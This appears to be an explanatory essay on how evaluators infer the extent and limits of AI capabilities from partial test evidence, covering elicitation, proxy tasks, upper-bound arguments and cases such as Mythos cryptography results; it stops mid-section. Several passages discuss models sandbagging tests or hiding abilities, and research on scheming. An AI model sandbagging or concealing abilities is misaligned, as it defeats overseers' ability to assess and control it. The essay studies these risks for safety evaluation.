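# What Partial Evidence of an AI Capability Shows About Its Extent and Limits

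## Capabilities, demonstrations and bounds

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur make a pathogen. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. Governments and independent organisations run similar tests. The results help a company decide who may use a model and with what safeguards. The evidence is always partial, because testers see a model succeed at some tasks and fail at others, under conditions they chose. From that, they have to judge how far an ability extends and where it stops. Showing that a model can do something is often easy, and most of the difficulty is in showing that it can't.

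### The basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model that writes working attack code when it can run and debug programs may fail when it can't, and both results are correct. They usually include a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A statement like "the model can hack" is shorthand for one that names the model, the scaffold and the circumstances.

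A propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) likewise distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. The European Union's code for developers of advanced models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists offensive hacking and evading human oversight as capabilities, and making things up and "power-seeking" as propensities. A model can have a capability without the matching propensity, or the propensity without the capability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that is dangerous because it obediently helps a malicious user. Propensity still affects the results of capability tests, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as a model that can't do it.

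A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can and cannot do, usually a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Red-teaming is a search, by people or programs, for harmful abilities or outputs. Evaluators normally fix the tasks in advance, while a red team changes its approach as it learns what works.

Often nobody can test the dangerous act itself. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that no one can ethically check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but testers can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. That test is a proxy task, a safe or simpler task that stands in for the dangerous one. Testers infer the danger from the proxy score, and that inference can be wrong even when the score is accurate. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*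 (2026) argues more generally that predicting performance on new tasks requires an estimate of the underlying ability, not just scores on particular tasks.

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance with better prompts and tools, more computation, and sometimes extra training. The same model can look weak or strong depending on how much elicitation the testers did.

### Why a release decision needs an upper bound

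When a system completes a task, it demonstrates that it can do the task under those conditions. If the success is genuine, the demonstration sets a lower bound, a level of capability the system certainly reaches. If the answer was in the training data or the scoring program had a bug, the result does not establish this bound. Testers can check for both problems.

An upper bound is a level that the system does not exceed, and a developer who wants to release a model without stronger safeguards needs one. Let T be the level of ability at which the model becomes dangerous enough to need those safeguards (developers' policies call this a capability threshold), L the highest level that testers have seen, and C the highest level anyone could get out of the model. L is never above C. If L is at or above T, the model needs the safeguards, and how far C is above L matters less. If L is below T, C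 may still be on either side of T, so the developer needs good grounds for believing that C is no higher than some level U that is below T. Successful attempts can't establish U because they only raise L.

Success is stronger evidence about a model's capabilities than failure. One working attempt proves that a model can do a task, but proving that it can't would require ruling out every prompt, tool, budget and round of extra training that someone might use, and testers have tried only some of them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have elicited a model's best performance.

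Shah and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are more willing to draw conclusions from failures. They treat poor performance on well-chosen proxy tasks as evidence that a model lacks the matching dangerous ability, provided the testers did enough elicitation. They call it an open question how much is enough, which makes the two positions closer than they sound. The main question is whether anyone can tell when testers have done enough. Researchers disagree about whether tests can show that an ability is absent at all, but nobody in this exchange thinks a failure is as informative as a success.

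The notation's one flaw is that it places ability on a single line, and a simple example shows that one number can't describe ability.

### One hacking task out of twenty

Suppose that evaluators give a model 20 hacking tasks. Each task is a practice computer system with a planted weakness and a hidden string of text, and the model succeeds if it gets in and reads the string. The model has a command line and the usual scanning tools. It gets one attempt at each task, with $50 of computing for each. No one helps the model or defends the systems. It solves one task by finding a flaw in a website's login form. On the other 19, it runs out of budget or stops without an answer.

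This model, with these tools and at most $50, got past this login form once, which is a solid but very narrow lower bound on its ability. Determining how far the ability extends also requires finding out how reliably the model succeeds, across how many kinds of task, up to what difficulty, and under what conditions.

A single success leaves the model's reliability unknown. The model might break that login form every time, or it might have been lucky. How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry many times unnoticed needs only an occasional success, while someone who gets one chance before an alarm goes off needs a high success rate.

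The score combines how many tasks a model can solve with how reliably it solves them. Suppose Model A always solves the login task and never solves any other, while Model B has a 5% chance of solving each of the 20 tasks. Both solve one task on average, so a score of 1 out of 20 is consistent with either model. If each model gets 50 independent attempts at every task, Model A still solves only one. Model B has a chance of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, of solving any given task at least once, so on average it solves about 18 of the 20. Even a well-measured score only carries over to similar tasks. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that gets 60% of a standard set of questions right should do about as well on more questions from that set, but that real situations do not come from the set.

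The score of 1 out of 20 doesn't show how difficult the login task was. It could take a beginner ten minutes or a professional two days. Evaluators need a separate measure of difficulty, and the time a skilled person would take is a common one. Even with such a measure, one solved task is only one data point about how difficult a task the model can handle. The model may have found a shortcut that made a hard task easy, or failed at simpler tasks for a reason unrelated to its ability, such as a tool crash.

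When people repeat a result, they leave out the test conditions more often than anything else. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what an evaluator should record: the exact version of the model, how the evaluator accessed it, its settings, its tools and its budget. The record should also include any human help and the absence of defenders. If an evaluator had told the model to look at the login form, the success would belong to both of them. A real company may have staff who watch for intruders and shut them out, and the invented test doesn't show how the model would fare against them. The test might also understate what the model could do for a real attacker, who might spend $5,000 where the evaluators spent $50.

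### What the nineteen failures leave open

The test leaves four questions about limits unanswered, so the 19 failures do not yet show where the model's ability ends.

A failure on a single attempt may not repeat, because a model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will usually fail when it gets only one try. Model B above fails 19 tasks in a typical run even though it can do all of them.

The evaluators chose one scaffold, one set of prompts and one budget, so a better effort might have turned some failures into successes. Shah and colleagues suggest aiming for about the effort that a motivated bad actor would put in, but they add that there is always some further way to improve a model's performance. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model that can do most steps of an attack might pick up the missing one from material it reads during the task, and that it is hard to predict from the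 failures when that would happen.

A test score can understate a model's capability. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal on a hacking task counts as a failure even if the model has the skill. A model may also sandbag, performing below its ability on a test, possibly to avoid restrictions. In both cases the score reflects a propensity, so an evaluator would be wrong to treat it as a limit on capability.

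A model's failure on the tasks may not show a limit on what it can do outside the test. People usually worry that proxy tasks are easier than real attacks, which would make a success look more alarming than it is. When a model fails, the worry is that the tasks are harder than real attacks, which would make the failure look more reassuring than it is. A practice system has one planted weakness, while a real company may have hundreds of accidental ones, plus employees who click on links. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that proxy tasks may be too narrow, and that a model with more freedom might use approaches the testers never tried. Failing all 20 tasks would not rule out that possibility.

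How well evaluators must bring out a model's abilities depends on the risk they are assessing. If the risk is human misuse, they only have to do it better than the likely attackers. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle, at least against amateurs. It is much harder against a state with its own experts. If the risk is a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes, they argue that even the best human effort is the wrong comparison, because the model might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

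### How evaluators test a model before release

In practice the work starts with threat modelling, described by Shah and colleagues, in which the developer works out who might misuse a model, what they would do with it and how much damage would follow. The developer uses this to pick the level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards, and then the proxy tasks that should reveal it. Some are multiple-choice questions, some are open questions that an expert grades, and others are practical tasks that the model attempts with a scaffold, like the 20 hacking tasks. In a human uplift trial, people attempt something difficult with the model's help, and the evaluators measure how much it helped.

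Evaluators must also choose which version of the model to test. The version that the public will use refuses many dangerous requests, so its scores reflect those refusals as much as its capability. Evaluators therefore want a "helpful-only" version, one that does not refuse. They also want it because someone who steals the model, or downloads it if the developer publishes it, can often remove the refusals with a little extra training. A helpful-only version may not already exist. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) explains that developers who train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time have to build a helpful-only version specially for the tests. The EU code generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the "model" whose risks the developer must assess.

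The evaluators then elicit the capability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires companies that sign it to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, and to match what likely misusers could manage. Details of the set-up matter to anyone reading the scores later. In its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the institute looks for details such as the tools, the model variant, the human scores for comparison, and the scores that would count a capability as present or absent.

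Red-teaming accompanies the fixed tests, and the term covers two jobs. Shah and colleagues mostly use red-teaming to attack the safeguards of a model that already has a dangerous ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has experts probe for the ability itself, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Outside evaluators usually test models too. The EU code requires this unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that these evaluators should get access to the versions with the fewest safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos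 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Anthropic says it tests several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. For Mythos 5.1, it ran several of its biological tests on an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals would have lowered the scores. Even that version occasionally refused, though Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions. Applying those scores to the released model assumes that it has much the same abilities as the snapshot.

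## What having a capability means and whether its absence can be shown

An evaluator who reports that a model lacks a capability needs some account of what having it would involve. Psychologists and philosophers worked on this problem for people and animals long before anyone tested a language model, and evaluators have borrowed from both disciplines.

### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is how it behaves on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to make sense of speakers' mistakes, as the psychologist Firestone explains in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has slipped despite knowing the past tense of "swim". A listener who gets lost in a very long sentence knows the grammar but has run out of working memory.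 An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, however, does lack the knowledge.

Psychologists tell these cases apart by removing whatever else might explain a failure. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did expect things to fall. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which Firestone considers better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

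The same method works on machines. Some image classifiers made a seemingly bizarre error, confidently labelling patterns of visual noise as crossword puzzles, but they could only choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from such a list tended to agree with them. In another case, researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine did little or no better than guessing, although they easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching. Neither image quality nor a restricted choice of answers explained this failure, so Firestone treats it as a real gap in what those networks could do.

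A failure can therefore be good evidence that an ability is missing, if the testers know what other obstacles might have caused it and have dealt with them. Nim's teachers knew that his vocal tract was an obstacle to speech. When a language model fails a hacking task, the cause might be the prompt, the tools, the budget, the scaffold or a trained habit of refusing, and nobody has a complete list of such obstacles.

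### Success when the model is "trying"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) build a definition for AI models by rejecting simpler ones. Having a capability requires some reliability, because a single success might be luck. They imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including working attack code. But if it chooses from 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular 100-token program is 1 in 10^500, and it would be silly to say that it can program.

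Perhaps a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people who work on machine learning assume something like this. The conditions include the prompt, the scaffold and the settings for choosing among possible outputs. But a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. A model that follows the instruction "Whatever I ask, output 57" will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. Memorised answers cause the same problem in real tests, and GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard dataset of causes and effects.

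Their own definition adds the condition that the model is trying. A model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries to do X. They use "trying" to mean that the model's output is best explained as directed at doing X, without claiming that the model has intentions. To check whether a model is trying to add, an evaluator changes the numbers, which should change the answer, and then rewords the question, which shouldn't. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail these checks and counts successes among the rest. Refusals aren't counted, so this definition explains why a model that refuses a task may still have the ability.

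The checks are weakest where safety depends on them, which is when a model fails on purpose. Suppose a model gives every sum as one too high, so that 23 + 34 comes out as 58 and 24 + 34 as 59. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it passes both checks and counts as trying to add and failing, even though it must be able to add to be wrong so consistently. A person would soon spot this pattern, but a model that failed hacking tasks on purpose might not leave one. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't settle what an output is directed at, and they suggest also examining the computations inside the model.

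Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has an ability if there is at least one set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. It lacks the ability only if no such set exists, which makes absence harder to establish than presence. They recommend that evaluators try several sets of conditions and conclude that the ability is absent if no successful set exists, but testing several sets can't establish that none does.

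A narrower definition makes the absence of a capability easier to show. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a capability as the targets a system can reach within given limits on work and input. By this definition, "the model can't break into this network with $50 of computing and a prompt of under 1,000 words" is a full statement about capability, and success with $5,000 wouldn't refute it. But the statement still covers far more prompts than anyone could try. The paper also calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. A lower bound on capability needs a sound test, and an upper bound needs a complete one, because with an incomplete test the model may have done the task in a way the scoring program didn't recognise.

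### When training reveals an ability and when it creates one

Evaluators often fine-tune a model, or give it extra training, to see what it can do. If it then succeeds at a task it used to fail, they have to decide whether the original model had the ability. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a new model but accept that success after very little training is indirect evidence about the original.

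Harding and Sharadin apply their definition to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer and which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests. They think it mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, not how well it does them when it tries, since clever prompts or a little more training can bring the behaviour back. Training that worked perfectly would be a problem for the definition. If no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet the definition might still count it as capable because it might succeed if it tried. One repair is to require that the model has a reasonable probability of taking an action that leads to the result. For a release decision, whether the model counts as having the ability also depends on users' access, since someone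 who can retrain the model may be able to recover an ability that no prompt can elicit.

Language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense they could produce anything, just as UNIFORM could. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore consider what a model can produce in practice, within a limited budget of attempts, search and training. On this account, training reveals an ability if it makes those outputs more likely and creates one if it adds new outputs to them.

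Training can greatly raise a model's score by revealing an ability it already had. Developers often use a kind of reinforcement learning that rewards good outputs but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. Ideally, this training gives each output y a new probability proportional to p(y) × exp(R(y)/β), where p(y) is its original probability, R(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β is 0.1. The training multiplies the odds of success by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises the success rate from 0.1% to about 96%. This would look like a new ability in a test with one attempt per task, even though the original model already had a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

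Li and Liu therefore suggest checking whether the original model can produce the behaviour if it gets many more attempts. Extra attempts may not be enough for tasks that require a long series of unlikely steps. For those, the model might need tools, a search through partial solutions or feedback along the way, and Li and Liu count gains from such additions as closer to creating a capability. The verdict also depends on how many outputs are sampled, so an evaluator who samples 100 may call an ability new when one who samples 100,000 would have found it in the original model.

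Another way to draw the line is to measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, train a model on examples one at a time and, before each one, measure in bits how badly it predicts the right answer. They add up these measurements and subtract the total the finished model would get on the same number of new examples. If the first total is 150 bits for 100 examples and the finished model would average 0.5 bits per new example, the training put about 100 bits of useful information into the model.

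When a model already has an ability, Donoway and colleagues expect it to need little information from training in total and to gain steadily less from each example, because the examples only have to show it which existing skills to use. When training teaches something new, the gain per example can rise at first. They report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand cut the information it later needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports that a single example was often enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 of a model's parameters recovered up to half of the gain from fine-tuning.

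Before fine-tuning, a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score. The measurement also needs examples with correct answers, depends on the training method, and so far covers only training on such examples. It is useful because it shows how much training someone else would need to bring out the ability. An attacker cares about how much training a skill takes, not whether the training revealed or created it. An upper bound on the abilities of a model that attackers can retrain therefore has to include whatever they have the resources to teach it.

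### The argument that tests can't establish upper bounds

Nobody can tell whether testers have got a model's best performance, and Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that more testing of the current kind won't solve this problem. A test records only the performance the testers got, not any better performance they missed.

A model's best performance can also rise after its release, as people invent new scaffolds, prompts and training methods. In an example that Barnett and Thiergart cite, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success at exploiting one class of software flaw from 5% to 71%. The original testers might have used every method they knew and still published a figure that was far too low.

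A model may pick up a missing skill during a task, through what researchers call in-context learning. This possibility undermines a common safety argument, in which testers divide a dangerous activity into component skills and show that the model lacks some of them. Barnett and Thiergart add that even a model that narrowly fails at every component might improve enough during the task to succeed.

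I think this argument works against guarantees and proves less about evidence.

A model's failure on a test can be informative even if testers didn't get the very best out of the model. They only need to test it well enough that a model with the ability would probably have succeeded. Later scaffolds have drawn out abilities that earlier tests missed, which is a reason to doubt that testers usually test this well, but their skill could change.

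### What a reassuring result assumes

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions that must hold before a developer can treat a failed test as a sign of safety. There are three for a model that already exists.

- The evaluators have thought of every way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The proxy tasks are necessary steps, so that a model that can't do them can't do the dangerous thing either.
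- The evaluators have brought out enough of the model's ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three when the danger is human misuse, if the evaluators understand the threats as well as the attackers do and have better access to the model. When the danger is a model acting on its own, they see no current way to justify the last two, and they expect the first to be much harder to justify too. Such a model might notice a route to harm that no person would, or take one that doesn't require the skills the proxy tasks test.

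Developers also use today's tests to judge whether the next model will be safe to train, which requires seven assumptions. Three are the ones above, applied to future threats and to precursor abilities, the simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. The developer must also assume that the precursors must come first, that the gap between them and the dangerous ability is long enough to react, that someone is tracking everything that makes models more capable, and that the resulting forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart consider the tracking feasible, but they don't think anyone can currently justify the assumption about the gap, since a precursor and the dangerous ability might share a cause and appear together.

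### Probabilities in place of guarantees

Some evaluators concede that no test will ever prove that a model is incapable of something under every future technique. Such a proof would take a far deeper understanding of AI models than anyone has. They argue that developers can make decisions without one if they have a well-founded estimate of the odds that the model could do it.

A failed test lowers the probability that a model has a capability. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 50% chance that a model can do some dangerous task. If their tests would catch the ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 9%. If their tests would catch it only half the time, the chance is still 33%. Evaluators can make this calculation without perfect elicitation, but they need to estimate how often their tests miss an ability the model has.

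Evaluators could get that estimate by recording how a model's scores rise as they spend ten or a hundred times more on elicitation, and how quickly elicitation methods improve from year to year. They would use these trends to forecast a range for what, say, a criminal group with $1 million could get out of the model within three years. If the top of the 95% range crossed the danger threshold, the developer would treat the model as dangerous. If later results showed that the forecasts had been too low, evaluators could widen their ranges. Finding no stable trend would also be useful, as a reason for more caution.

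A forecast can allow for what the testers missed, so it addresses the demand for optimal elicitation. It is less reliable when an invention breaks the trend. A range based on three years of gradual improvement may not include the effect of a scaffold that suddenly multiplies success rates. Evaluators would learn how often that happens by building up a track record, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that none exists yet and that few generations of models may be left before dangerous ones arrive.

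Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, makes the forecast even harder. Anyone can keep a copy and continue improving it, so a three-year forecast covers only the first three years of the risk. And if a model deliberately does badly on tests, its scores over time will understate what it can do.

### Bounds for a particular adversary

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper limit on how badly particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluator works out this limit from the models' best performance on a proxy task. The limit covers what certain people could do with those models under certain conditions, rather than what anyone could ever do with them.

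For human misuse, the testers stand in for the attackers. If the testers are at least as able as the attackers and have at least the same access and resources, then the attackers probably can't do anything the testers can't. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team has more people than the likely pool of such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. The evaluator only has to compare the two groups' skill and labour, which is a much more ordinary task than estimating the model's true maximum.

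The comparison works only for a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Real deployments change, so Redwood Research proposes treating them as a series of fixed ones and repeating the tests as methods improve. When outsiders publish a better scaffold, the red team can use it too, so it keeps its advantage over a lone attacker. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model if the new results are worse.

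Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this in principle, so the disagreement over misuse is mostly about whether real evaluators are good enough. They think current evaluators very probably miss important threats or get too little out of the models. Hiring more evaluators doesn't fully solve this, because a hundred contractors who all test the same three kinds of attack tell the developer little about a fourth, which a single terrorist might think of. States keep their abilities secret, so evaluators have no clear standard to beat. A state might not bother to get the most out of a model that is worse than its own staff, but Barnett and Thiergart expect it to invest heavily if the model offers something new or makes attacks much cheaper.

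Releasing a model's weights removes most of the advantages the comparison relies on. Attackers get the same model as the testers and can retrain it just as freely, and the developer can't take it back if a later test goes badly. Redwood Research says a developer probably can't find testers who match the entire machine-learning research community. The red team may still be better than any lone terrorist on the day of the test, but that terrorist can wait for the community's improvements. Theft of the weights has the same effect, so a bound that depends on the testers' better access also depends on the developer's security.

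When a model acts on its own, testers have no human attacker to imitate. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem, which it calls generalization-bounding elicitation. The developer has to put an upper bound on how dangerous the model could become when something in real use triggers behaviour that the tests didn't. Redwood proposes testing a stand-in model that behaves at least as badly as the real one might. The developer then has to show that the stand-in is at least as capable as the real model, and comparing testers' skills with attackers' doesn't help with that. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task may force a model to reveal an ability it is hiding, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this works only where people can supply examples to train on. The method therefore can't be used for kinds of attack that no one has discovered.

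## What a single demonstration shows

A genuine success, however narrow, sets a lower bound on what a system can do. That is enough to refute some claims about what the system cannot do. How much more the success supports depends on how it came about.

### What one example can refute

In June 2025, a writer on quantum security claimed in *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* that AI attacks "implementations and the people using them, never the math". On this view, AI might find mistakes in how programmers used a cipher, but not flaws in the cipher's design. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use, found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. In *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the same writer conceded that the broad claim was wrong. It would still have been wrong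 if the model had failed to weaken a hundred other cryptographic schemes.

How much one example refutes depends on exactly what someone said was impossible. The writer had also made a narrower claim, that a neural network can't learn to undo a modern cipher by training on encrypted text. The HAWK attack isn't evidence for or against that claim, because the model read papers and tested ideas, as a mathematician does, rather than training on encrypted text.

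Some researchers think the study of AI relies too much on single examples. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) compare research on whether AI systems can scheme, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, such as Nim Chimpsky's sign-language lessons. They argue that the ape researchers saw human traits in animals too readily, depended on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing, and that research on scheming should avoid the same mistakes.

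One sound example is enough to refute a claim of inability, but the ape researchers had trouble establishing that their examples were sound. If a chimpanzee makes two signs in a row, somebody has to decide whether it has formed a phrase. The same problem arises when a model writes something that looks like a secret plan. When a model recovers a secret key, hardly any interpretation is needed, because the key either works or it doesn't. Anecdotes are therefore much better evidence for abilities with a clear test of success than for scheming. Scheming is also partly a propensity, and a single example is poor evidence of how often a system does something.

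### Checks on a demonstration

Confirming that a model's output works does not show that the model would produce it again. If a model writes an attack program, anyone can run the program to see whether it succeeds. To learn whether the model would write it again, someone has to rerun the model, preferably someone other than its developer.

Even the first kind of check can be slow. Mythos Preview improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but nobody can run the attack because it would take too much computing. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. By contrast, the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was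 very easy to verify because the code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. Green also warns that models are better at producing results that look real than real ones.

A correct result can also sound larger than it is. Anthropic described the AES attack as 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, which is true of its running time. But the attack works on only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. If we compare attacks by their time or data requirement, whichever is larger, the best version improves on the 2013 record by a factor of about 6.5.

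The number of failed attempts also matters, because a report that mentions only the success doesn't show whether the model succeeds rarely or always. Failures on other targets matter too, since weakening three of 50 ciphers tried shows something different from weakening three of three. After Anthropic published other cryptographic results in November 2026, a group of more than 20 cryptographers asked AI companies to disclose what they had tried, what had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each system, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

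The cost of a success should also include those failures. If a team makes 20 attempts at $5,000 each and one works, that success cost $100,000. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which run will work has to budget for the full amount. But an attacker may spend less than a researcher on checking the result. Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the AES result and write it up, while an attacker can check whether an attack works by trying it on the target.

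Human guidance can be anything from an expert's hint to plain encouragement. In the first AES runs, the model refused to work on the problem because it considered an improvement impossible. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, it rewrote its own set-up to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three substantive messages, none of which contained any cryptography, though one stopped the model from switching to a different cipher. The researcher chose the target and kept the model working on it, which an attacker could easily do too. If the researcher had suggested the central mathematical idea, the result would be much weaker evidence of what an amateur could do with the model.

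A model may also have seen the answer during training. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can break ciphers, checks for this with a signature scheme called AIMer. Researchers published an attack on AIMer only after the tested models existed, so the testers assumed the models hadn't seen it, then looked for signs that they had. That attack's distinctive method never appeared in the models' work, and they found a more elementary attack instead. This is good evidence that they hadn't copied the published attack, though they may have learned the elementary technique from older papers, as a human would.

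The same test also shows roughly where the success ends. The attacker sees one secret used with many different public values, and the task gets harder with fewer values. Two models succeeded with 25 values, and none succeeded with 15. Varying the difficulty like this reveals more about a model's limits than one success with unlimited data.

Finally, a weaker model or ordinary software might do just as well. If a free scanning program finds the same flaw, the model's success is still real, but the model gives an attacker little they didn't already have. Developers and governments care about this comparison because they want to know what changes when a model becomes available.

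### One step in a chain

Most serious harms require several steps, and a demonstration often covers only one of them. Suppose an attack has ten required steps and a model completes each one 90% of the time. If success at one step doesn't affect the others, the model completes the whole attack about 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 80% per step, the figure falls to about 11%, and at 50% it falls to about 0.1%.

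Now suppose someone shows that the model can do the first step every time. This raises its chance of completing the whole attack only from 35% to 39%, and that still assumes it does well on the other nine steps. If it can't do one of them at all, it can't complete the attack alone.

Testing all ten steps separately doesn't settle the overall success rate either, because the failures may be related. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and all the failures fall on the same runs, the model could complete the attack 90% of the time. If each run instead fails at exactly one step, with the failures spread evenly over the ten, the model never completes it. Evaluators have to test the whole sequence to find the overall rate. For hacking, they do this on practice networks called cyber ranges.

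Retries can greatly increase the overall success rate. If the attacker gets a second, independent try at each step, the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and the overall rate rises from 35% to about 90%. This only works if a failed try doesn't alert the victim or use up something the attacker needs.

A skilled person can also do the steps that the model can't. Suppose the model succeeds at each of eight steps 90% of the time and at each of the other two only 5% of the time. Alone, it completes the attack about once in 900 attempts. With an expert who always gets those two steps right, it succeeds about 43% of the time. The model's weakness at two steps therefore protects against an amateur but offers almost no protection against that expert. A demonstration in which an expert helps can also hide the steps at which the model is weak.

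### The drug-discovery model, 2022

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022) describes how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new medicines, tried using one of its models to look for toxic molecules. Urbina told Scientific American that the process was no different from the company's usual search for drugs (*AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*).

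The experiment showed that people who already knew how to use such a model could easily get it to propose molecules that it predicted to be very toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes this as a "computational proof" and a wake-up call for the industry. Many people drew a much wider conclusion. Patja, Sewell and colleagues' *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (2022), a podcast with two of the researchers, states in its summary that the model could, within hours, design thousands of new biochemical weapons at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX.

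A list of molecules is only the first step towards a weapon. The predictions have to be right, and someone still has to make and use the substance. The people who ran the model were also experts, so the experiment showed little about what an amateur could achieve.

In April 2022, von Csefalvay's *A different shade of grey* called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons "unreasonable" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. If an attacker can already choose from known poisons, the lack of a new one probably isn't what is stopping them. This objection doesn't undermine the computational result, but it greatly weakens the inference from that result to a new danger. The computational result alone was enough to warn drug companies that they hadn't thought about misuse.

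### Mythos Preview's software exploits, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Outsiders couldn't try the model. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an early sceptic who complained that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear.

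The announcement covered two abilities, both of which an attacker needs: finding a vulnerability, or weakness, in software, and exploiting it to make the software do something it shouldn't. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two abilities.

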